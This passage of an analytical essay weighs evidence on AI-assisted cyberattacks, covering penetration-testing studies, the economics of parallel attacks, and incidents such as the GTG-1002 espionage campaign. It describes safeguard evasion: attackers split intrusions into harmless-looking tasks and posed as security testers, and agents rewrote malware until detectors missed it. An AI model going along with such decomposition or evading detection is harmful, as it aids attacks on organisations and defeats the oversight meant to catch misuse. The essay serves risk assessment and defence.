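The lack of trials matches a gap in the companies' safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum observes that these frameworks generally don't cover how highly skilled, well-resourced attackers might use a model, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm.

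Microsoft is the clearest exception. A model reaches Microsoft's Critical level if it can either give a low-skilled attacker meaningful help in finding and exploiting major vulnerabilities or enable an expert with ample resources to carry out new and effective strategies against hardened targets. Anthropic's wording could also cover professionals, because it includes models that "significantly enhance" sophisticated destructive attacks and doesn't specify who the attacker is.

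The Forum suggests that experts might matter less because they may get less immediate value from the models and may pay more attention to international norms. The reverse-engineering study supports the first reason, at least for 2024 models. But a small improvement for a very dangerous group can add more harm than a large one for a less dangerous group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices cause $10 million of harm a year and professionals cause $1 billion. If a model doubles the harm from novices and raises the harm from professionals by only 5%, it adds $10 million from novices and $50 million from professionals.

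The second point holds for some states and some kinds of attack. A government may avoid shutting down another country's power grid because it fears retaliation, but governments routinely spy on each other and expect it. Restraint has also failed before. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, destructive malware released in 2017. Criminal groups have even less reason to care about norms, and the best-known work at OC3 on RAND's scale.

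A more practical argument for leaving states out is that thresholds exist to trigger safeguards, and a state that builds its own model or runs an open-weight one will never encounter those safeguards. This seems right for the most capable states, but it is much less convincing for extortion gangs and smaller states, which may depend on the same commercial models as everyone else.

A model that can attack alone can certainly help a professional, but a model may also help experts before it reaches a company's threshold for autonomous attacks. Rapid7 judged that the publicly available model it used in March couldn't do the job unsupervised. With an expert, the model helped produce a complete attack on software that a great many organisations rely on. A test of the model alone, or of novices using it, could have missed this.

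Whether that would have been a serious miss depends on how long the researchers would have needed without AI. The model made little difference if they would have needed a month, but if they would have needed a year, it was already helping professionals a great deal before it could do the work alone.

### Whether steering still matters

That period may not last long for any given kind of target. In the spring, Rapid7 thought an expert was crucial. By August, after testing newer models, it thought the need had "lessened", although an expert could still multiply what the model achieved. It published no measurements for either claim. Rapid7 has since received access to Anthropic's restricted models and is evaluating frontier AI on zero-day research, so it may produce better evidence.

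Other results support this. Astra produced its browser exploit without any ideas from OpenAI's experts. Forescout, another security company, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 could find and exploit flaws without elaborate prompts. Using AI, Forescout also found four zero-days in one open-source program, including one that its researchers had missed when they analysed the program by hand. This doesn't prove that the AI was better, because a second search often finds something the first one missed.

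AI agents can do better on their own than when people steer them badly. In the student contest described in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, the best autonomous agent scored enough points for second place, at a cost of $96. Most human teams did worse, largely because they gave their AI assistants poor instructions. But only three of the 41 people in the study counted as experts, so it is very weak evidence of how a state hacking unit would do.

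Experts have also built some of their steering into the scaffold, the software around the model. For a different agent, Rapid7 turned its security testers' daily to-do lists into the program that decides what the agent does next. PentesterLab (2026) argues that most of the work of turning a model into a useful security researcher is building this software. Similarly, when UK AISI used AI to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort gave clearer results. One of them was an automated test that staff had to build first.

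Advice that an expert types during a run helps only that run, but an expert who builds the same advice into a scaffold can share it with anyone. A novice who downloads the scaffold then gets some of the expert's help. As more of these scaffolds become available, the difference between a model steered by an expert and an unsteered one will probably shrink for routine work.

An expert's contribution should shrink more slowly for the hardest targets. When a model can break something alone, an expert can add only speed, and even that may not matter much if the attacker can start ten runs and wait two days. If every run fails, though, someone has to work out why and suggest a different approach. Professionals are also the attackers most likely to care about the hardest targets, because a criminal who can't get into one company can usually pick another, while an intelligence agency often needs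 a particular one.

Astra failed all seven challenges in Irregular's Elite band, so they would be a good way to test this. Experts could attempt some with Astra and others without it, while Astra spent the same amount of time on all seven alone. Astra would need to try them alone again because, with more time or a little luck, it might succeed without help. Seven targets are too few for a precise estimate, but if experts with Astra solved several, and neither experts alone nor Astra alone solved any, that would be strong evidence that steering still matters.

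## Attack volume when staff time is no longer the limit

Many criminals avoid the hardest targets, where an expert's help matters most. They make their money from large numbers of easier victims, and their skilled staff's time limits how many they can attack. A test in parallel mode should show whether AI removes that limit, but no published test appears to do this fully. The closest is a study on a live university network, which shows what it costs to have an agent do a professional's job.

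### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals look for ways to break into a large research university's computer science network, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid each professional $2,000, gave them a student-level account and asked for at least ten hours of work.

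Several AI agents worked on the same network with the same instructions. The researchers built one of them, ARTEMIS. Its supervising model divides up the work and starts helper agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. The researchers ran two versions of it for 16 hours each and scored the first ten hours. Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and severity.

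| Entrant | Place out of 15 | Valid findings | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 13 of 13 | 111.4 | About $60 (average US salary) |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 2nd | 9 of 11 | 95.2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 7th | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | $18 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 11th | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | Not reported |

The ranking is only a rough guide. Ten professionals are a small sample, the winner had studied the network from outside before the timed test began, and ten hours is short for a job that usually takes one or two weeks. The scaffold also made a large difference. GPT-5 came seventh when run in ARTEMIS, eleventh in Codex and last in a third agent.

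Over the ten scored hours, the stronger version of ARTEMIS cost about $66 per valid finding and the cheaper one about $30. The professionals made 69 valid findings in total, counting a flaw once for each person who found it. At the average salary, each finding cost about $87, so the stronger version was only a little cheaper than a person. A gang interested in volume might prefer the cheaper version, which ranked lower but found more per dollar.

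ARTEMIS had up to eight helpers working at once, and 2.82 on average. Whenever a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS could immediately send a helper to investigate, whereas one of the best professionals noticed a vulnerable directory server and never went back to it. But all of the helpers were working on one organisation, so the study doesn't show how many organisations one person could attack at once.

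It also doesn't show how much supervision ARTEMIS needed. For safety, a member of the research team watched the agents the whole time, so each run took at least as many human hours as a professional's attempt. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would have blocked if they had come from an attacker.

ARTEMIS had blind spots that would matter more in a mass attack, because a hundred copies of the agent would probably share most of its strengths and weaknesses. By contrast, most of the flaws that the ten professionals found turned up in only one or two people's reports. ARTEMIS handled graphical interfaces badly and missed a way to take over a Windows machine through one, which eight of the professionals found. It also reported successful logins when the server had only sent it back to the login page. But it broke into an old server that the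 professionals gave up on because their browsers refused to load its page.

### What a parallel test should report

The first two figures to report are how many operations one person runs at once and how many minutes of human work each operation takes. The minutes largely determine how many operations one person can run, and they should include choosing the target, answering the agent's questions and checking whether a reported success is real. If a run lasts 15 hours and needs one hour of attention, an operator can in principle keep about 15 going at once. The real number will be lower if several runs need help at the same time.

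Cost per success comes third, and it should include staff time as well as failed runs, because a cheap run that produces many false reports can be expensive to check.

The fourth is how far failures and detections carry over from one run to another. Suppose an agent succeeds in 5 of 100 attempts, each on a different company. If the failures were bad luck, trying the other 95 again should produce a few more successes. But if only five of the companies had a weakness the agent could use, another round would produce none. Repeating each attempt several times would show which explanation is right. Detections need a separate check of whether a company that catches one run can use what it learns to help other companies block theirs.

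A reasonable test would give one operator using AI a working week to attack 50 different simulated companies, with defenders who warn each other. The same operator, or a similar one, would also attack comparable companies without AI. AISI's 12 runs on Zero Energy show how reliably a model can take over a single network, but there were no other networks to attack and no defenders to exchange warnings.

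### The arithmetic for a team of ten

Attack volume can rise even when an agent is worse than a person. For example, if ten people each work 2,000 hours a year and spend 20 hours on each attempt, they make 1,000 attempts a year. If 10% of those succeed, the group has 100 successes.

Now suppose AI does most of the work and each attempt needs only one hour of supervision. The group can make 20,000 attempts. If the success rate falls to 5%, the group still succeeds 1,000 times, ten times as many as before.

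These numbers are invented, but the cost and length of a run can come from a real test. Help Net Security reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. At that rate, 20,000 runs would cost $3.36 million and take 308,000 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so finishing them within a year would mean keeping about 35 runs going at all times.

The 5% success rate is lower than the model's 100% on Zero Energy because it allows for the parts of an attack that the range leaves out, such as getting in from outside and avoiding the defenders.

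The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successes | Model cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, 20 hours per attempt | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | None |
| AI, one supervised hour | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 | $3.36 million |
| AI, one supervised hour, far less reliable | 20,000 | 0.5% | 100 | $3.36 million |
| AI, five supervised hours | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | $672,000 |
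| AI, one supervised hour, plus 40 hours of staff work after each success | 6,667 | 5% | 333 | $1.12 million |

If each attempt takes one hour of supervision, the success rate could fall to a twentieth of its original level before the group lost its advantage. The gain shrinks as supervision increases, from tenfold at one hour per attempt to twofold at five hours and none at ten.

The last row is probably the most realistic, because a break-in doesn't pay by itself. Someone has to work out what the stolen data is worth, negotiate with the victim and collect the money. If this takes 40 hours per victim, the group would have only 83 successes without AI and still about four times as many with it. But even if the attempts needed no supervision, ten people could handle only 500 victims a year. To handle more, the group would have to automate the follow-up work or hire more people, who might not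 need to be hackers.

Money is another constraint. If staff cost $60 an hour, the original group spends $1.2 million a year, or $12,000 per success. With AI and one hour of supervision per attempt, each success costs $4,560, but the total rises to $4.56 million. A group that can't raise its budget could afford about 5,260 attempts and would have about 263 successes, a serious increase from 100 but much less than tenfold.

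The model bill could also be higher than $3.36 million. The $168 figure is the median cost of a successful run, but a failed run may continue until it reaches its token limit. If every failed run used 100 million tokens, which cost about $230 per run, the bill would be about $4.5 million.

### Why small targets become worth attacking

So far the example has assumed that each victim is worth the attacker's effort. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) ask how AI changes which victims are worth attacking. They write that criminals have long had to choose between putting a lot of work into one valuable target, such as a bank, and using one generic attack on millions of people. Careful work on each of a million people has been far too expensive.

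Their model of the attacker's profit is simple:

value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Suppose an attacker expects to make $1 from each user of a program, and a person needs $5,000 worth of time to find and exploit a flaw in it. A program with a million users is well worth attacking, but attacking one with 1,000 users would lose $4,000. If AI cuts the cost to $100, attacking the smaller program would make $900. Hardly anyone has checked the great many small programs for flaws, because neither criminals nor honest researchers had much to gain.

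Carlini and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the code of 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. This cost $270, and the model reported flaws in 54 of them. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 19 were real, three of them severe. They told the developers, and only one replied.

They judged that this wasn't yet profitable at 2025 prices, and the hidden labour of checking the model's reports makes it even less so. If checking each of the 54 reports took half an hour at $60 an hour, it would cost $1,620, six times as much as running the model. The three severe flaws affected at most 3,000 users in total, so an attacker would have to make at least 63 cents per user to cover the search and the checking. The model also couldn't build working exploits for these flaws. Newer models can build and test exploits, which removes much of the human work in this calculation.

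AI may also increase the profit from each victim. Ordinary ransomware locks every victim's files and demands payment, but some victims have backups and no reason to pay. A model could read a victim's files and look for whatever that person would pay most to keep private. In a collection of emails from 150 employees of Enron, the failed energy company, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that one of them was having an affair. Processing the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, too much to spend on most victims, but prices for a given level of ability have fallen quickly. GPT-4o mini was better than the original GPT-4 at finding passwords in the emails and cost less than a hundredth as much.

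Carlini and colleagues argue that unreliability doesn't matter much to criminals, because if 10% of attempts fail, they lose only 10% of the value. That holds for a search through downloaded code, but on a live network, a failure that alerts one victim may also make later attempts on others less likely to succeed.

### What still limits the number of attacks

A shortage of suitable targets could end the growth early. If only 4,000 organisations are worth attacking and within reach, 20,000 attempts would average five per organisation. Where attempts fail because of good defences, the extra four add little. Other gangs can use the same model and will find the same weak companies, so each gang's share could fall even as total attacks rise.

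Criminals must also launder the money they make. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, calls this the key operational constraint on criminal income. Laundering often depends on people who agree to move the money or are tricked into it, and any of them may be caught or keep the money. The constraint is weaker for groups with an established laundering network, which a new gang would lack even if it had a good AI agent. North Korean hackers, for example, laundered $160 million within two days of stealing $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

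Computing power is a smaller obstacle as long as attackers can use a commercial service, since 35 simultaneous runs is a modest load for a large AI company. Running a model privately takes more equipment. Ee and colleagues estimate that the first fully autonomous attack systems might need tens to hundreds of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. That is expensive for a small gang but not for a state or a rich criminal group.

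Commercial services can close attackers' accounts. At the median for Zero Energy, 20,000 runs would use nearly 1.5 trillion tokens, so the group would have to spread its work over many accounts to avoid standing out. If the runs look alike, finding one account could help a developer find the rest. Refusals are less dependable than account closures. In the university study, Claude Code refused the task, but ARTEMIS got no refusals from the same underlying model.

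Account bans don't affect open-weight models, which have recently trailed closed ones by only a few months. A ban may therefore only delay a patient attacker until an open model can do the same job.

The limit most specific to parallel attacks is that one detection can spoil many attempts. Defenders often recognise an attack by its signature, a trace such as a piece of code or a pattern of network traffic. If defenders learn a signature after the first 500 of the 20,000 attempts, and it blocks 90% of the rest, the first 500 produce 25 successes and the other 19,500 produce about 98. That total of about 123 leaves the group hardly better off than it was without AI.

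That example assumes that defenders share the signature and act on it quickly. The group makes about 55 attempts a day, so each week of delay allows about 380 more. After the Zero Energy result, according to Diario TI, the NCSC advised continuously monitoring systems that must stay exposed to the internet and patching them within hours instead of days.

Ee and colleagues expect agents to get around signatures by varying their code and behaviour, which would make it hard for defenders to connect one attack with another. This is plausible, but so far only a forecast. GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's evasion exercises. The exercises don't establish how often real attacks would set off an alarm, but if nearly half did, 20,000 attempts would give defenders more than 9,000 chances to learn something, far more than they would get from an intelligence agency that makes ten careful attempts.

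### Agents that need no operator

A group could escape most of these limits if its agents also did the work around the attack. Ee and colleagues use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for a system that can run a whole campaign for weeks or months without human help. Such a system would have to be at least as capable as an OC3 operation on RAND's scale.

Ee and colleagues divide the extra work into five jobs. The agent has to set up the computers it runs on, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid detection and shutdown, and improve itself as defences change. If people still do some of these jobs, their time limits how many campaigns can run. In one 2025 test that Ee and colleagues cite, agents could navigate cloud providers' websites but struggled with the identity checks needed to open an account.

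For a rough forecast, Ee and colleagues estimated when models would succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert a month. They extended one trend in programming tasks and another in cyber tasks, which gave dates between late 2028 and mid-2030. The later date now looks too cautious, because it was based on the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubling every eight months, and Lyptus Research later measured 5.7 months. Extending the Lyptus trend from its results for GPT-5.3 Codex gives a month of work sometime in 2028.

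A 50% success rate may not be enough for a long campaign, because a mistake at some steps ends the operation. GPT-5.2 could complete programming tasks over six and a half hours long at 50% reliability, but only 55 minutes long at 80%. Partial autonomy is useful well before AI can reliably run a whole campaign, as a state-backed group showed in 2025 when it had AI do most of the tactical work against about 30 targets.

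An attacker who removes the operator loses a chance to catch mistakes. The hour of supervision in the earlier example limits the number of attacks, but during that hour someone might notice that an agent has broken into the wrong organisation or is doing unintended damage. Ee and colleagues point out that states may therefore prefer to automate separate parts of an operation and keep people in charge of the whole.

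### Many small losses and simultaneous attacks

If each of the 1,000 successes costs its victim $50,000, the total loss is $50 million a year, compared with $5 million from the original 100. Some of the victims may go out of business. But the attacks are spread over the year and over unrelated companies, so customers can usually go elsewhere and repair firms can help victims as the attacks occur.

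The same number of break-ins can do much more damage if they take effect at the same time. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each need a specialist team for ten days to recover, and that 50 such teams exist. If the attacks are spread evenly over a year, about 27 organisations need a team at any time and nobody has to wait. Their downtime adds up to 10,000 days. If all 1,000 go down on the same day, the teams need 20 rounds to help them all, and the last organisations recover after 200 days. Total downtime is then 105,000 days, more than ten times as much.

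The difference matters most for services that people can't replace. Some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days after an AI-powered hack, according to Engadget. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that separate AI-assisted attacks targeted the Canadian government and the European Commission. People could lose both their income and their medical care if benefit payments, banks and hospitals all failed in the same week.

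An attacker who wants this effect has to stay hidden in many networks until the chosen day, instead of using each break-in as soon as it succeeds. A test of attack volume doesn't measure the ability to stay hidden. Suppose each foothold has a 0.1% chance of discovery per day and the attacker has to wait 90 days. With 20 footholds, the chance that defenders find none of them is about 17%. With 1,000, it is practically zero, and a single discovery may lead investigators to others. A criminal gang that extorts each victim straight away mostly avoids this problem.

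Past wars also give some reason to doubt that volume alone leads to catastrophe. Russia launched an unprecedented number of destructive cyberattacks when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. According to Ee and colleagues, the most consequential one only disrupted Ukrainian military communications temporarily, and missiles and bombs did far more damage. They attribute this partly to a shortage of staff to keep up the attacks, a shortage AI could relieve. But they also note that cyberattacks are hard to tailor and to rely on, and that many industrial plants have mechanical protections, such as pressure relief valves, that no software can override.

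Temporary disruption is easier to cause than physical destruction, but it can still last a long time. Companies can restore many office computers at once from backups, but industrial control systems often need specialist engineers to reprogram them one by one, which could take weeks. If attackers hit several power or water companies at once, the number of these engineers could affect the harm as much as the number of successful break-ins.

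## What real attackers have used AI for

One real operation comes close to the hypothetical team of ten in the labour arithmetic. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing the next month, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, gave a preliminary estimate that the model had done the work of a ten-person team under one human operator.

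### GTG-1002: professionals, agents and 30 targets

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed, and Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. It detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first attacks it could confirm, and banned the accounts it found over the next ten days.

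The group built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each intrusion into small technical tasks, which looked legitimate in isolation, and handed them to separate copies of the model. The operators also claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences. Their tools were overwhelmingly open-source programs that professional testers also use. Graham told Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques.

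Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. A person entered a target, and the model explored the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them, often for several targets at once. A person had to approve the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic counts perhaps four to six such decisions per hacking campaign.

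Two examples from the campaign show how little time the decisions took.

| Stage | Model's time | Operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw, exploit it and look around inside | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Copy a database and sort it by intelligence value | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

Together the two stages took 3 to 10 hours of the model's time and 7 to 30 minutes of the operator's. At that ratio, one person could supervise 20 to 25 intrusions at once. A parallel test should measure this kind of figure, and this one comes from a real attack. It is probably too high, because people account for less than 5% of the time in these examples, while Anthropic puts human effort at 10 to 20% of the whole campaign. If effort means working time, one person could supervise only about four to nine intrusions.

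Some of the extra effort probably went into checking the model's work, because it often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. An amateur might have wasted days on these errors. Professionals could catch them, but checking took up time that the model was supposed to save.

No single testing mode matches how GTG-1002 used AI. Professionals built the scaffold, chose the targets and checked the results, while the model carried out most of each attack alone. The group also ran many attacks at once. An autonomous test with a standard scaffold would have left out the professionals' contribution, and an expert-steered test on one target wouldn't have accounted for the number of simultaneous attacks.

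The group probably gained labour more than new ability. A state-sponsored group could presumably already do everything the model did here, and an OC3 operation on RAND's scale has a staff of ten professionals. A handful of intrusions out of 30 could mean a success rate of 10 or 20%, but that rate is less informative because nobody knows how ten people without AI would have done against the same organisations.

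### Doubts about the account

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that defenders could look for, and said existing tools could already do what Anthropic described. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the traces privately with technology firms and research labs but didn't want to make them public.

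Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cyber defence agency, gave Anthropic credit for the disclosure. But she pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, or how often people had to step in.

Klein conceded that people built the scaffold, which he called the hardest part of the operation. A person also had to review the model's list of a target's systems before the model tested them. The 80 to 90% figure covers tactical work, so it apparently leaves out the preparation. Anthropic also corrected its public summary, which at first said the model had made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says thousands of requests, often several per second.

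Easterly's question is hard to settle because Anthropic could see what Claude did but not what the operators did elsewhere. Anthropic inferred the division of work from the pace and volume of requests. These are good evidence that the model worked alone for long stretches, since a person can't type several requests a second, but much weaker evidence of how much human labour the whole campaign took.

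Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer watches for misuse when they could have used a private one. She suggested that they wanted Washington to notice. Graham's simpler explanation, in his written testimony, is that the group probably chose Claude because it was good at programming and at working as an agent. Anthropic based its attribution to China partly on the technical infrastructure and the choice of targets, and partly on when the operators worked. They kept office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

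### FortiGate: many devices, weak passwords

In early 2026, a much less skilled attacker broke into many more victims' systems. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. These devices are firewalls that also let employees connect to a company's network from outside. Amazon's investigators think the attacker was a Russian-speaking individual or small group looking for money, with low-to-medium technical skill. The attacker could run standard hacking tools, which puts them above a novice and probably around OC1 or OC2.

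The devices had login pages open to the internet, weak passwords and no second login check, so the attacker got in without exploiting any flaw in them. Some organisations owned several of the devices, so there were fewer than 600 victims. In multiple organisations the attacker then took over the central system that manages user accounts and targeted the backups, as extortion gangs often do before locking a victim's files. AWS doesn't report that anyone's files were locked, so the financial harm is unknown.

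One attacker used AI models from at least two companies for planning, programming, choosing commands and writing reports. In one case, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked for a plan for getting further into it. The attacker had so many custom tools that investigators would normally have expected a well-funded development team to have built them.

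Nearly everything beyond the simplest attacks failed. The models' instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker struggled whenever a network differed from the plan, and could not debug an exploit that didn't work. Many targets had installed their updates or closed the relevant services. In notes on one victim, the attacker described the most important systems as well protected. When a target was too hard, the attacker moved on to an easier one.

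AWS believes that the campaign would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. That seems right for the work inside the networks, where someone had to make sense of many unfamiliar systems. It is more doubtful for the break-ins to the 600 devices, because almost any attacker can exploit weak passwords with a simple script that tries common ones on a long list of machines. The device count, which made the headlines, is therefore a poor measure of how much AI helped.

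According to Assured (2026), the attacker was using a publicly available tool to connect models to hacking programs in December 2025, and had replaced it with a custom system called ARXON within eight weeks. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes how ARXON passed information from a victim's network to models including DeepSeek and Claude, which returned attack plans and ranked the targets during the intrusion. ARXON was probably cruder than GTG-1002's scaffold, but a person of limited skill had used AI to help build it in two months, and Klein considered this kind of software the hardest part of the Chinese operation.

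### How the method spread

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic found GTG-1002's way of working in every class of attacker it investigated, from intelligence services to lone individuals. Some attackers built their own scaffolds, and others downloaded free ones that do much the same job.

A French-speaking hacktivist, GTG-50029, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14. The hacktivist used a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress against at least four sites, and ran the campaign for a month on stolen keys to AI services, so other people paid for the computing. A criminal, GTG-50020, used similar methods to attack about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that included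 two undergraduates, had AI agents look for flaws around the clock and collected more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in one month.

GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group, used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its malicious programs. If one did, the agents rewrote the program and tested it again until nothing detected it. Ee and colleagues had forecast this, and at least one capable group now does it routinely. This makes it less likely that a signature from a single detection will block thousands of later attempts.

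Anthropic chose these cases because they were the most notable, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse. None of the attacks used Anthropic's strongest models. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. In several of the most serious intrusions, a person directed every step. More autonomous AI lets an attacker do more at lower cost, but the harm also depends on who the victim is and what the attacker takes.

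### What 832 banned accounts asked for

Notable cases cannot show what most malicious users do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only accounts with enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and leaves out other accounts that Anthropic banned in the same period.

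Each account received a risk score out of 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- up to 35 points for threat, which covers the user's intent, technical skill and attempts to avoid detection
- up to 35 points for how far the model could help with the request, and how much the interface allowed it to automate
- up to 30 points for the actual or possible impact

Guru and colleagues deliberately added the parts of their score, whereas the four-factor formula multiplies its parts. An inexperienced user with no bad intentions who happens to build a dangerous exploit with an agent might score 0 for threat, 30 for the model's help and 25 for impact. The sum of 55 is enough to get the account noticed, while the product would be zero. The disadvantage is that the score ranks cases by how much they should worry defenders and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

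The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the difference is nearly 23 percentage points and its standard error would be about 3 points if the accounts were split evenly between the two periods.

The underlying change may be smaller than it sounds, because many accounts could have scores close to the threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), an average increase of about 6 points would raise the share from 33% to 56%.

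Better detection could also produce such a rise, even if attackers' behavior stayed the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use the model in each half-year. If the company catches 40% of the low-risk attackers and 20% of the higher-risk ones, a third of the accounts it bans are higher-risk. If it later catches 51% of the higher-risk attackers and still 40% of the others, that share rises to 56%. This is a serious possibility because Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 around the middle of the study year and improved its cyber detection in response. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed.

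What users asked for also changed. Requests related to finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and those for automated data theft by 6.2%, while requests to develop tools and other capabilities fell by 12% and those for phishing by 8.6%. This fits the view that attackers were moving from preparation to live operations, but better detection of live operations would change the mix in the same direction, so it isn't independent evidence.

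### The weak link with skill

Guru and colleagues found that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for roughly 8% of the variation in the other components. Removing skill from the score hardly changed the ranking. The number of techniques an account used was about as uninformative (r = 0.27). GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

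This looks like strong evidence against sorting attackers by skill, but the skill grades may be wrong. Claude graded each user from their prompts and tool use, and an expert who delegates a whole job in one short sentence may look like a beginner. Grading errors make a correlation look weaker than it is.

The selection of accounts may also hide part of any real link between skill and harm. Anthropic might notice an account because its user was skilled or because the requests were especially harmful. Unskilled users who made less harmful requests would more often escape notice, so the unskilled users in the sample would tend to be those who made harmful requests.

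The correlation also doesn't directly measure damage, because the rest of the score is Anthropic's own assessment. Nobody has compared the scores with what victims lost. I think the result is good evidence that people's skill is a poor predictor of what they ask a model to do, but weak evidence about whether skilled attackers cause more harm with it.

Only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement (going from one machine to another inside a network), while 69% used it to develop tools and other capabilities. Those 54 accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as strong a sign of a high score. That link may partly be due to the extra weight Anthropic's score gives to the most harmful activities.

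The study covers only users whom one company detected. It leaves out attackers who ran an open-weight model on their own computers, used another company's model, or avoided detection. These attackers are probably more careful than the people in the study, and perhaps more skilled, so the 6.5% could understate how many attackers use AI inside networks.

### Whether attackers adopt what a model can do

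AISI's ranges mostly test whether a model can move through a network, which few of the banned users asked it to do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, researchers at Cisco, argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that such gaps are a general problem. A capability test shows that a model could do something harmful, but the risk also depends on how often attackers would use the model for it and how much more harm they would do as a result.

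Attackers are expected to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them attack more victims, needs little expertise or helps them avoid detection. Its effect then depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it brings in new attackers.

Language models could write convincing phishing emails by the end of 2022, but the FBI recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Another monitoring group saw phishing drop suddenly that year after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Scammers were apparently not limited by their ability to write emails. Some may prefer clumsy emails, because only the most gullible people answer them. A high score on a test of how well a model writes could therefore have led people to wrongly predict a rise in phishing.

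Lukošiūtė and Swanda also asked three models 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot. The models answered at least 90% of them, and the two best were right slightly more than half the time. The researchers still judged the risk only moderate, because the answers sped up known methods without allowing much larger attacks, and users needed some knowledge to benefit. RAND's trial later found much the same for novices with chatbots.

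The attacks that used AI agents look different under the same criteria. GTG-1002 could attack more organisations per operator. The FortiGate attacker got cheap software and needed less expertise. GTG-1002 was exposed by its use of a commercial model, and Anthropic found it within two weeks, but GTG-20006 used AI to hide its programs better. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had written that agents still required custom scaffolds and a great deal of skill, and that more attackers might adopt them if this changed. By August 2026, free scaffolds had lowered these requirements.

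The paper also discusses a good counterargument. Nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will take up, so developers should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. The speed of events since 2025 supports this, because a developer that had waited for evidence of widespread use before testing agents would have had very little time to prepare safeguards.

Their request for better baselines is harder to dispute. AWS could have said much more about uplift if it had known how many of the 600 devices an ordinary password-guessing program would have opened in the same five weeks. A comparison with standard scanning tools would have helped in the same way for GTG-1002. Investigators rarely have such comparisons, because they arrive after the attack and see only what the attacker did with AI.

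### Sorting attackers by skill or by method

Four of the cases show how skill and organisation can come apart.

| Case | Skill | How the attacker organised the model | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Professional | Custom scaffold, with human approval at set points | About 30 targets, a handful of intrusions |
| FortiGate attacker | Low to medium | Public tool, then a custom planning system | Over 600 devices, repeated failures on hardened systems |
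| GTG-50029 | One hacktivist, skill unclear | Free scaffold with helper agents | 42 targets, at least 14 intrusions |
| GTG-20006 | Professional | Automated workflows, with a person choosing each target | More than 20 targets |

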